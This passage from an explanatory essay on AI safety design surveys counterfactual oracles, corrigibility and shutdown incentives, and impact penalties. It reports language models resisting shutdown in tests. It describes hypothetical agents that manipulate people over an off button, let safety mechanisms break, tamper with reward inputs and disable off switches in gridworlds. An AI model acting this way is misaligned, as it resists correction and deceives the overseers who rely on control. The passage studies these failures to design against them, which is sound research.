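Only a forecast of 10.5 comes true when published. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published answers would therefore have an incentive to forecast 10.5, and publishing that forecast would raise the company's profit by 75 per cent. The experiment shows how far hidden and published answers can diverge, but it does not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because such a simple network could not manipulate anyone.

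### Practical limits

The oracle learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, it gets one scored example per hundred questions. Erasing answers more often would speed up learning, but people would lose more of the answers they asked for. Holtman avoids real erasures by simulating them only in the system's planning model, but that model must then correctly predict what happens when nobody reads the answer.

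The erasures must also be unpredictable. If the oracle could predict that people would read an answer, it would expect a reward of zero whatever it wrote, and would have no incentive to be accurate. The automatic scoring system must also resist manipulation, because it processes the hidden answers.

Another difficulty arises if, after an erasure, the operators put the same question to a second oracle and read its answer. If the first oracle foresees this, it will predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer may affect the outcome. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value of F when both answers are hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again after an erasure. People can safely ask one oracle many questions at once, provided a single erasure hides all the answers.

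Some answers can be scored only if somebody acts. For example, if people ask whether a medical treatment will work, somebody must give the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's answer. This is still level two, because it only adds another action to the experiment, but it rules out asking about treatments that nobody would try without advice.

For questions like these, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers think are safe. People read its answers and act on them. For example, they could ask it which research project to fund, and also fund another project chosen at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its choice did than the random one. The short list makes manipulation harder, but an answer can still be self-fulfilling if a project succeeds partly because the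 oracle chose it.

### When people want to know what will really happen

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual oracle often describes the wrong situation. It assumes that the person asking never learns the answer, but someone who asks a question intends to read the answer. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how much they invest and how hard everyone works.

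For some questions, the useful answer is the one that would be correct if nobody read it. Town officials who ask how much damage a flood will do may want to know what will happen if they don't act on the forecast. That forecast is still useful if it proves wrong because people built barriers. But the founder wants to know her real chances, which include the effect of her reading the answer, and a counterfactual oracle doesn't predict those.

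Giving her a forecast that stays true after she reads it poses a problem because there may be several such forecasts. In Heitzig's example, forecasts of 10, 80 and 90 per cent would all come true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that even an AI that only makes correct predictions could then choose which one to bring about. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without goals of its own.

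The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others are developing this proposal at the research organisation LawZero. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, cite the counterfactual oracle as a source for their approach to the problem. During training, they ask how likely an event would be if the system answered q, for many values of q. They call these questions counterfactuals, but each is a level-two query, P(event | do(answer = q)).

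*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains why the system must treat its answer as an action. If it treated its own forecast of a crash as evidence, it might conclude that the economy was already in trouble. If it treats the forecast as an action, the forecast can change only its beliefs about the future.

Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed set of data. Its training may not reward or select it for what happens after people read its predictions. Developers may not choose between versions of the predictor by their accuracy after release, because that could favour versions that make their own forecasts come true. Later events can enter the data for a future training run, but only as ordinary records. Never scoring the effects of published answers removes the oracle's incentive to influence events through its answers,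 which Armstrong and O'Rourke instead remove by hiding the answers they score.

Separate software then decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = P(event | do(answer = q))

If several forecasts do, the software chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as a rule to pick the safer one. If none does, it can publish the one that comes closest. The system as a whole still influences the world, but any preference between outcomes is in the written rules, not hidden in the trained network.

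### Can a predictor without goals still steer?

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the danger with a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range is correct, so a perfectly accurate predictor could still steer the number. It could keep the number near 10 by forecasting 75 per cent whenever the number is below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it is above.

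Bengio and colleagues propose a mathematical test for such steering. Up and down are mirror images in this example, so if a predictor favours neither direction, its forecasts at opposite values, such as 5 and −5, should add up to 100 per cent. The predictor that steers towards 10 fails, because it forecasts 75 per cent at both. But a predictor that steers towards zero passes, with forecasts of 25 per cent at 5 and 75 per cent at −5. They acknowledge this gap, and they apply the requirement only to the training process, since a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

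They therefore need a further argument that training will not produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Their main theorem bounds the probability of this by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective about equally well, and the factor by which training might increase that share. They argue that both are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in training rewards such coordination. This is plausible, but they have not measured either number, so the theorem gives little assurance.

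Heitzig would have the oracle report a range, which removes the choice between self-fulfilling forecasts. A fixed rule selects the smallest range that remains correct however readers narrow it down. Under fairly mild conditions, chiefly that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, this range runs from what would happen with no answer to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on. For the company that earns 6 without a forecast, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

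If the startup had a 40 per cent chance of success without a forecast, and repeated forecasting lowered this to 10 per cent, the oracle would report 10 to 40 per cent. The founder would not learn that a forecast of 90 per cent would also have come true. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast, but she would learn very little from its range of 10 to 90 per cent. Someone has to choose between the two versions, but the designer can do so in advance.

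Heitzig's rule also needs only level-two predictions, but it needs many of them, because the oracle has to estimate how people would react to reports it never publishes. Publishing reports at random would supply the data, but it would also give people forecasts that contradict the system's own estimates. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes, and adding the results to the training data. What a system learns from these situations may not apply to investors or voters, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe predicting accurately when the prediction affects the outcome as an open problem.

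## Accepting shutdown and correction

An agent that works for months is harder to switch off than an oracle that gives one answer and stops, because the agent can foresee that people will try to stop it if they find halfway through that its goal is wrong. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of trouble. A capable AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

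Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction in at least four ways:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as an off button, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

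They study a simple case in which an agent acts, people either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. Suppose a robot earns 10 if it keeps working and 2 if it shuts down, and there is an even chance that people will press the button. If it doesn't try to influence them, it earns 6 on average. It could instead give up some of its work to persuade them not to press the button. This would cut the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent, but the robot would earn 9 instead of 10 if it kept working. Its average would rise to 8.3, so it chooses to persuade them.

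If shutting down earned 20, the robot would have an incentive to get people to press the button, and might do something alarming to make them press it. A shutdown reward of exactly 10 removes the incentives to cause or prevent shutdown, but only until circumstances change. If the robot won a lottery, for example, it would have more to lose by shutting down, and so would again have an incentive to prevent it.

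Some language models have resisted shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which thirteen models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When instructed to comply, o3 still avoided shutdown in 2 per cent of runs and Grok 4 in 72 per cent, while GPT-5 never did. In a follow-up by other researchers, three leading models stopped resisting once they were told exactly how to comply. Unclear instructions may therefore explain much of the behaviour, but a clear instruction does not change the incentives of an agent that actually maximises a reward.

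### Compensating an agent for shutdown

Soares and colleagues examine a method called utility indifference, which Armstrong had proposed. Let U_N be the agent's utility from its normal task and U_S its utility from shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensation that depends on its earlier action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

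If the robot leaves people alone, the compensation is 10 − 2 = 8, so it scores 10 whether or not they press the button. If it persuades them not to press it, the compensation is 9 − 2 = 7 and it scores 9 either way, so it leaves them alone. In general, an action's average score is now E[U_N | not pressed; a], and the agent will not give up any of its score to change the chance of shutdown.

The formula averages over the occasions on which nobody happens to press the button. The agent's action is an intervention, but the state of the button is only an observation, so the formula doesn't contain do(pressed) or do(not pressed). Nor does it give the reward the agent would have received if nobody had pressed the button, though that is a natural way to describe it. That reward would be a level-three quantity, because it concerns the same occasion with and without the press.

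Soares and colleagues show that this can go wrong. Suppose an agent watches a coin toss that gives it 10 for heads and nothing for tails, an average of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm, and with nobody else near the button, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The average for unpressed cases is therefore 10, and the agent receives 10 after tails too. It therefore builds the arm, acting as though shutting down after tails could stop the coin from landing tails.

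They suggest that replacing conditional reasoning with counterfactual reasoning might solve this. There is more than one way to do that, as we can see by changing the amount the agent receives after the arm presses the button.

| What the agent receives after tails | Amount | Average score with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| The average when nobody presses | 10 | 10 |
| The average if someone kept the button from being pressed | 5 | 7.5 |
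| What this toss would have earned without the press | 0 | 5 |

With an intervention in the compensation alone, the agent still gains 2.5 by building the arm. The gain disappears only when the compensation fits the particular toss.

The agent can calculate this compensation as a forecast when the button is pressed, even though it sounds counterfactual. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, base it on everything the agent has observed so far. The compensation equals the reward the agent could expect from then on under its old goal, minus the reward it expects under its new one. Both amounts are level-two predictions about the results of a policy. After tails, the agent can expect no reward from its old goal, so the arm gives it no advantage.

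Their example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. The robot earns about 0.50 points per customer if it hands them out honestly, and 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, because it can then sell more drinks. The compensation, paid when the robot moves to the bar, cancels what it expects to earn there, so it has no reason to give wristbands to people who look too young.

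Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a design that is level three in form, in which the robot works out whether this customer would have a wristband if it had always checked for identification. The robot infers the customer's age from what it has seen (abduction), supposes that its policy was always to check (action), and predicts the result (prediction). Here the answer depends only on whether the customer is an adult, which a check could establish. They point out that this design is unsuitable when people need real control, as with an off button, because the agent would respond to an imagined instruction instead of the one it was given.

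### Why the agent lets the button break

Adjusting the compensation to the situation doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose its normal task gives it a utility of 100 if the machines ignore the shutdown button, and 99 if it does the extra work to make them obey. If people press the button, the shutdown utility is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they keep running.

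The agent still writes software that ignores the button. The lower shutdown utility raises the compensation by 1,000, so the agent loses nothing when the machines keep running, and it saves 1 unit of work. The rule of thumb on the explanatory page *utility indifference*, "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", would have flagged this design. Better counterfactual reasoning would not help, because the compensation is meant to make the agent indifferent to what it loses in a shutdown.

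The agent might also delete the compensation from its reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it could do this without expecting to gain or lose anything. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full value of the new goal, which would give the agent a small reason to keep the compensation.

### Setting the button by intervention

A variant called causal indifference drops the compensation. It scores each policy by

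E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)]

The agent plans for one world in which something keeps the button up and another in which something pushes it down. Its actions can't affect which world it is in, so it has no reason to influence the button. The arm no longer gains it anything, because the coin is still fair when something keeps the button up. On the building site, machines that ignore the button score 100 − 1,000 = −900 and machines that obey it score 99, so the agent makes them obey.

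These are level-two quantities, and a designer could measure them by jamming or pressing the button at random. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) describes such a device. On rare, random occasions, a hidden mechanism either blocks the button or presses it, and the agent's utility counts only on those occasions. They resemble the erasure events used to train an oracle. *All the indifference designs* calls the version with observations an "evidential" counterfactual and the version with interventions a "causal" one, but neither is level three in the sense used here.

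One of two problems Taylor identifies is that the agent makes bad bets, because it plans as though the button's state were unrelated to what people wanted. Suppose people want to press the button half the time, and a bet wins 2 if the button's state doesn't match what they want and loses 1 if it does. The agent values this bet at +0.5, but it would lose almost every time because the button's state nearly always matches what people want.

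The other problem is more dangerous. In some of the worlds the agent plans for, people try to press the button, find it jammed, and attack the agent by other means, such as bombs. To prevent this, the agent may manipulate people beforehand to make them less willing to resist. Both problems arise because the intervention breaks the usual link between people's intentions and the button, so the agent correctly predicts the results of its actions, but for a world that almost never occurs.

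### Planning for a world without an off button

Holtman draws separate diagrams for the world an agent acts in and the world it plans in. The learning world is the real one, where the agent acts, records what follows, and stops if somebody presses the button. The planning world is a model that the agent builds from those records, altered so that pressing the button has no effect on what the agent can do next.

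The agent gains nothing directly by protecting itself from the button, because its plans don't include being stopped. Holtman adds two automatic stops that work in the same way. One stops the agent after a fixed time, and the other stops it if it expects to achieve its goal so well that it may have become too powerful for people to oversee.

All of this requires only level two. The agent has to predict what would follow from its actions if the button were disconnected, which the designer could in principle test by disconnecting it. The agent never has to work out how a past shutdown would have gone under different conditions. In practice, it will have few records of people pressing a button that does nothing, so its predictions about such cases may be poor.

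The same method can protect people's ability to correct the agent's goal. In Holtman's example, an agent reads its reward function from a terminal. It can either make 10 paperclips, which the current function rewards with 10 points, or type in a new function that gives 10^10,000 points at every later step. An agent that plans for the real world types in the new function. Holtman redraws the arrows in the planning world so that the current function scores every future step, a change that is also one of the remedies for reward tampering. Typing in the new function then gets the agent no points now and no more than usual later, so it makes paperclips.

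But the agent may have other reasons to interfere. The terminal is made of metal, which the agent could turn into paperclips. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping scrap metal closer. An agent might also find that threatening people increases production, and that its threats work better if it first blocks access to the button. In simulations of a similar design, people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work, much like the people with bombs in Taylor's example.

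The design also gives the agent no reason to repair an off button that breaks, because the button has no effect in the world the agent plans for. The agent may therefore meet the first part of the definition of corrigibility but not the third.

### Defining human control

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) start from the result they want and ask what would guarantee it. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might discourage a user from ending the conversation or open a new window after the user has asked it to stop. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions.

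| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Obedience | P(agent shuts down \| do(user asks)) = 1 |
| Vigilance | The user asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, continuing has a lower expected utility than shutting down |
| Caution | The user's expected utility under do(agent shuts down) is at least zero |

Vigilance, obedience and caution together guarantee that the user's expected utility is not negative. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutting down, a vigilant user asks the agent to stop and an obedient agent does so. The result is on average at least as good as always shutting down, and caution keeps the expected utility of always shutting down at zero or above. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that a sensible user would never switch it off.

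All three conditions are at level two. The definition of obedience uses an intervention because the agent must be ready to stop even in situations where this user would not have asked it to. A weaker form of obedience requires only that the agent stop whenever the user actually asks.

Vigilance is a comparison of two forecasts, like a patient's choice between two treatments. It looks more like level three because Carey and Everitt define it using a potential outcome, the user's utility if the agent shuts down. But they condition only on what the user knows when deciding, before a shutdown could have affected anything.

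None of the conditions compares what happened to a user with what would have happened to the same user without the agent. Caution uses a fixed neutral level, zero, which the designer has to choose. Even setting it to the average utility of people without the agent wouldn't require counterfactual reasoning, because a trial could measure that average. The definition therefore permits counterfactual harm to some users if the average utility across users is high enough.

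Carey and Everitt also ask whether the user would stay in control after a change of mind. They call an agent non-obstructive if, for each of a range of possible changes in the user's values and behaviour, the user would do at least as well on average with the agent as with an immediate shutdown. This condition can still be level two, because it compares averages within each altered model.

One chatbot fails this test even though it always shuts down when the user would want it to. It manipulates the user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, their utility would be −1, compared with 0 for a shutdown. A chatbot that obeyed the user without manipulating them would pass.

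Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, provided the change of mind doesn't make the user less vigilant. This condition is level three as they define it, because it requires that a user who is vigilant in a given case would also be vigilant in that case with different values. But if the user is already vigilant in every case, the condition requires only that they are vigilant in every case after the change, which is level two. Comparing the same case under different values therefore matters only for agents that fail to ensure vigilance, and shutdown instructability already excludes those agents.

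Utility indifference and causal indifference remove the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown request, but they leave any other incentive to deceive the user, so neither guarantees vigilance. In an example from Carey and Everitt, misleading the user increases the agent's ordinary reward. Under both kinds of indifference, the agent misleads the user, who then sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown they need. The user's expected utility is −1/4, which is lower than it would be with an immediate shutdown.

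A designer could instead impose the three conditions as constraints on whatever the agent maximises. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this would require knowing the user's true utility function, and a designer who knew it could tell the agent to maximise it. They hope that approximations will be enough, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the user, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. The missing knowledge is mostly about what people value, and counterfactual reasoning would not supply it.

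An agent might learn those values from the user. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the off-switch game, in which an agent is unsure of its true objective and treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep the switch working. It uses level-one reasoning to interpret the person's decision and level-two reasoning to choose an action.

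But the agent may misinterpret people. In another example from Carey and Everitt, it manipulates a user in a way it believes will distort their request, then corrects for the distortion. If it is wrong about the distortion, the user's expected utility is −2/3. If it had left the user alone and obeyed, their expected utility would have been 2/3 whether or not its belief was true.

### Having no preference about when to stop

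Thorstad sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that explains why so many designs fail. Suppose an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. The theorem makes six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care about interfering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent will interfere if it has any preference between the results of being shut down and of continuing, either pressing the button to be shut down or trying to prevent the press so it can continue.

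Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. The agent prefers more paperclips to fewer if it will run for the same length of time either way, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. This differs from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between a short run with 10 paperclips and a long run with 100 would choose the long run if it yielded 101. An agent with incomplete preferences would still have no preference, so nobody has to calculate an exact compensation and keep it up to date.

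The agent won't prevent shutdown if doing so would leave it with one fewer paperclip in both short and long runs, because it would do worse for any given length of run. For the same reason, it won't give up a paperclip to repair a broken shutdown button. *The Veto Variable* notes that, unlike the agent in the off-switch game, this agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its objective.

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to move around small grids collecting coins. The agents received less reward if they kept choosing runs of the same length. They learned to choose between short and long runs at random, and to collect coins effectively in both. The reward depended only on the coins collected and the lengths of the runs that took place, so the training objective was factual. Success on small grids is weak evidence about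 agents that can persuade people or write software.

An agent could still manipulate the button if its designer compared actions by their average results among runs that turned out to be long, and separately among runs that turned out to be short. The arm that presses the button after tails would make every long run lucky and every short run unlucky, so an agent that gave more weight to long runs would build the arm. The designer could avoid this by setting the run's length by intervention, which is still level two.

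Thorstad mainly objects that technical solutions of this kind carry a high "safety tax", or loss of usefulness. Whether this loss is justified depends on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the evidence on that is limited. Thorstad also questions the assumption that an agent cannot care about interfering with its shutdown button. A dog that wants to eat something disgusting may still drop it when its owner asks. But Soares and colleagues warn that simply penalising interference gives the agent a reason to search for kinds the penalty doesn't cover.

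Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose an agent whose goal is to be shut down. This objective is factual, because it depends only on whether the shutdown happens. If the agent became able to escape people's control, it would press its own off button, and the shutdown would warn people that it had a dangerous ability. Soares and colleagues point out that until then, the agent has an incentive to manipulate people into pressing the button, perhaps by doing harm. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is less serious than it looks.

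## Side effects measured against a world in which the agent did nothing

An agent that always accepts shutdown can still do damage before anyone presses the button. A robot carrying a box across a room may walk into a vase because its goal mentions only the box. Its designer could subtract points for broken vases, but would then have to list everything else in the room. An impact penalty avoids this list by subtracting points for changing the world in general. A path-specific objective removes the agent's reason to use a delicate state, but does not penalize the agent for changing one by accident.

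Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the agent a utility of u − μR, where u is its score for the task, R measures its impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. To measure impact, we need a baseline world for comparison. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review three:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
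- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

### Comparing states and comparing expected values

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, penalise an agent for putting states of the world out of its own reach. If S is the current state and S′ is the baseline state, the penalty is

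d(S; S′) = Σ max{0, C(S′; s) − C(S; s)}

The sum is over every possible state s. C(S; s) is the "coverage" of s from S. In the simplest version, this is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from S to s. A discounted version also gives less coverage to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose a room contains two vases, and the baseline is the room with both intact. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken, so the penalty is 2. Breaking the other vase as well would raise the penalty to 3, so the agent still has a reason to spare the second vase.

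Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*, uses a set of auxiliary goals instead. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The goals can be random, because breaking equipment or spilling paint affects an agent's ability to achieve many goals. In simple tests, five random goals were enough to make an agent avoid side effects.

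Relative reachability compares the agent's current state with the baseline state. Attainable utility preservation compares two expected values, both calculated from the state in which the agent is choosing, so it averages over the random outcomes that could follow. It penalises gains in ability as well as losses, partly because an agent that avoids shutdown gains the ability to pursue almost any goal.

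### Offsetting and interference

Researchers have tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. In one by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. With the starting-state baseline, agents took the sushi off the belt because the person eating it would change the world irreversibly, a behavior called interference. With the inaction baseline, agents generally left the sushi alone, because the person would have eaten it even if the agent had done nothing.

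In another version, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. Under the inaction baseline the vase would be broken, so an intact vase can count as a side effect. Some agents rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

Turner and colleagues compared the baselines using attainable utility preservation. Their tests included a similar vase, a moving pallet that the agent should not block, and an off switch that the agent could disable to reach its goal.

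| Baseline | Puts the rescued vase back | Blocks the pallet | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | No | No |
| Stepwise inaction | No | No | No |

The agents in the table planned nine steps ahead. An agent that looked only one step ahead disabled the off switch even with the stepwise baseline. If it did nothing now, it could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it immediately seemed to make little difference. With the discount rate in the tests and staying on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1. It would be 250 if the agent compared disabling the switch with actually being shut down.

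Relative reachability with the inaction baseline also led to offsetting in these tests, but not in those of Krakovna and colleagues, who used the undiscounted version. That version does not penalize the agent for leaving the vase intact, because the agent could still break it later. Turner and colleagues used discounting, so the agent kept losing points while the vase was intact.

The stepwise baseline also has a weakness. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. The inaction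 baseline does give it a reason, because the vase would have stayed intact if the agent had stayed at home.

Closing the door is a desirable kind of offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer the inaction baseline, and suggest using the task reward to prevent harmful offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase is intact. Naiff and Goel add that undoing old changes can be harmful, since other people may have come to rely on them.

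The 2020 paper also rewards agents for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a baseline, the agent took the sushi in every episode. When the reward counted only tasks that would also have been achievable after inaction, the agent never took it. When a neural network estimated the reward, the baseline reduced how often the agent interfered from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The agents learned what inaction leads to from their own experience of doing nothing, which is level-two data.

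Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method creates no incentive to interfere, but their proof covers only deterministic worlds. The gridworlds were deterministic too, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) notes that this is true of the AI safety gridworlds in general. Levels two and three give the same baseline in a deterministic world, so these experiments could not show which level an impact penalty needs.

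### The vase and the tremor

Suppose a tremor has a 50% chance of happening whatever the agent does. A tremor will break a vase unless somebody protects it. The agent sweeps the floor, the tremor comes, and the vase breaks. The penalty is 1 if the vase is broken but would be intact in the baseline world.

If the baseline world has the same tremor, the vase is broken there too and the penalty is 0. This comparison is level three.

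The designer could instead run a new simulation of the room with an inactive agent. The tremor occurs in only half of these simulations, so the expected penalty is 0.5 for a breakage that the agent did not cause. This baseline uses only the level-two probability P(vase intact | do(nothing)). *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* similarly observes that when chance is involved, the penalty under the stepwise baseline partly measures the randomness of the environment.

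Naiff and Goel say that the inaction baseline involves counterfactual reasoning, because the agent was in fact switched on. But their formula is level two, because it starts from the initial state and samples the baseline from a model of inaction. It therefore samples a new tremor, although their description implies keeping the one that actually happened.

Simulating a fresh tremor also gives the agent an incentive to interfere beforehand, which the inaction baseline is supposed to prevent. If the agent leaves the vase alone, the vase will break half the time, and half of those times the simulated vase will be intact, so the expected penalty is 0.25. The agent can reduce this to zero by protecting the vase.

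A third method compares probabilities instead of individual outcomes. It subtracts the vase's chance of surviving, given the agent's action, from its chance if the agent does nothing, and penalises the agent only if the action lowers that chance. The table also includes the option of moving the vase to a windowsill, where the tremor can't hurt it but an unrelated gust of wind has a 50% chance of knocking it off.

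| Comparison | Leave the vase | Protect it | Smash it | Move it to the windowsill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tremor | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fresh tremor | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chances of survival | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Comparing chances requires only level-two information, yet it gives the same penalties as using the shared tremor for the first three actions. Using a fresh tremor gives the wrong penalties because it compares one random outcome with another, not because it lacks level-three information. Attainable utility preservation avoids this mistake by comparing expected values. It would also penalise the agent for protecting the vase, because it counts gains as well as losses.

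The two good methods give different results for moving the vase to the windowsill. The move replaces one risk with an equal one, but a quarter of the time the vase breaks when it would have survived where it was. The dispute over whether the agent should lose points for this is the same as the one over the two guns and the two antidotes.

Krakovna and colleagues give an example that seems to require level three. A person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent of cases. They conclude that we want to compare the agent's effects with one specific counterfactual, not an average over all of them.

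Expected values can handle much of this if the agent updates them as it learns more. Before anyone arrives, smashing the vase lowers its chance of survival from 90 per cent to zero, so the agent incurs a large penalty. Once the agent sees that the person is about to hit the vase, it predicts that the vase will break if it does nothing, so it incurs no penalty for letting the vase fall. Level three adds something only when the outcome depends on chance events that the agent can't foresee, as with the gust and the tremor.

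### Replaying the same random numbers

In a simulator, the designer can make the level-three comparison directly, as with a path-specific objective, by running the simulation twice on the same random numbers, once with the agent's actions and once without. A starting number called a seed determines those random numbers.

Starting both runs from the same seed does not always give them the same chance events. Suppose the agent opens a drawer, and the simulator uses the next random number to decide whether the drawer sticks. Every later event in that run then gets a different number from its counterpart in the other run, so the tremor may occur in only one of them. The designer can prevent this by assigning a separate random number to each possible event. This requires the designer to decide which events count as the same in both worlds, but in a simulator that decision is written into the code.

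Krakovna and colleagues propose using the random seed in this way, but say it is unclear how to do so outside simulations. The real world has no seed to replay. Some chance events leave a record that serves the same purpose. For example, a seismograph records whether there was a tremor, which a household robot can't have caused. But if a person came into the room, the robot's noise may have attracted them, and no instrument records whether they would have come had the robot been switched off. An agent trained in a simulator may remain cautious in the real world, but nobody can calculate the same penalty there without assuming what would have happened in such cases.

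### When sharing chance events is a mistake

Holding every chance event fixed can also give the wrong answer. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly for that reason, and Alice wins. If everything else stays the same in the baseline world, the breakfast changed the result of the election. But Armstrong and Levinstein think the AI's impact should count as low, because nobody could have predicted this effect and many other small events could also have changed the result.

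They therefore compare probabilities estimated in advance. If Alice's chance of winning is about the same with and without the AI, the penalty is about zero. A level-three penalty would be large for almost any action, since in a chaotic world even lifting a finger can eventually alter the weather. It would mainly favour doing exactly nothing, and it can't help the agent choose between actions that all have similar chances of changing the distant future.

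*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, takes the level-two approach. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. To measure side effects at the end of an episode, SafeLife continues the simulation for 1,000 steps and runs another in which the agent never acted. It then compares the two distributions of states. This requires a lot of computation, but unlike the starting-state baseline, it doesn't treat normal changes in the patterns as side effects.

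Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a way to give the inaction baseline a clear level-two meaning. The signal that switches on the AI would pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI would then randomly stay off, much as an erasure event randomly hides an oracle's answer. They use ordinary conditional probabilities for simplicity, but say that one might prefer causal or counterfactual ones.

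### What counts as doing nothing

At either level, the designer has to choose the default action. If a self-driving car does nothing, it crashes, which would spill a passenger's coffee anyway, so spilling the coffee would not count as a side effect. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer a baseline in which the car follows the road safely, but the designer has to define such a baseline separately for each task. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had warned that the inaction baseline is a problem when inaction has bad results.

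An agent could also build a second agent to do its work and then do nothing itself. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that in a deterministic world the first agent's stepwise penalty would then be zero, because its behaviour would match the baseline. Comparing the world with one in which the first agent never acted would catch this, if the penalty measures changes in the world and not just in the first agent's own abilities. Predicting the second agent's effects before building it would also help, and both remedies need only level-two predictions.

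*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes fixing the default action in advance by contract, so that an operator can't see the charge for an action and then pick whichever default makes it smallest. The contract also lists the external things that matter, such as financial ledgers, databases and security permissions. An action has a side effect if it changes the probability distribution of any of these from what it would be under the default action, and the agent can't reverse the change quickly and cheaply. Despite the word "counterfactual" in the title, this definition is level two.

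## What competence alone forces an agent to learn

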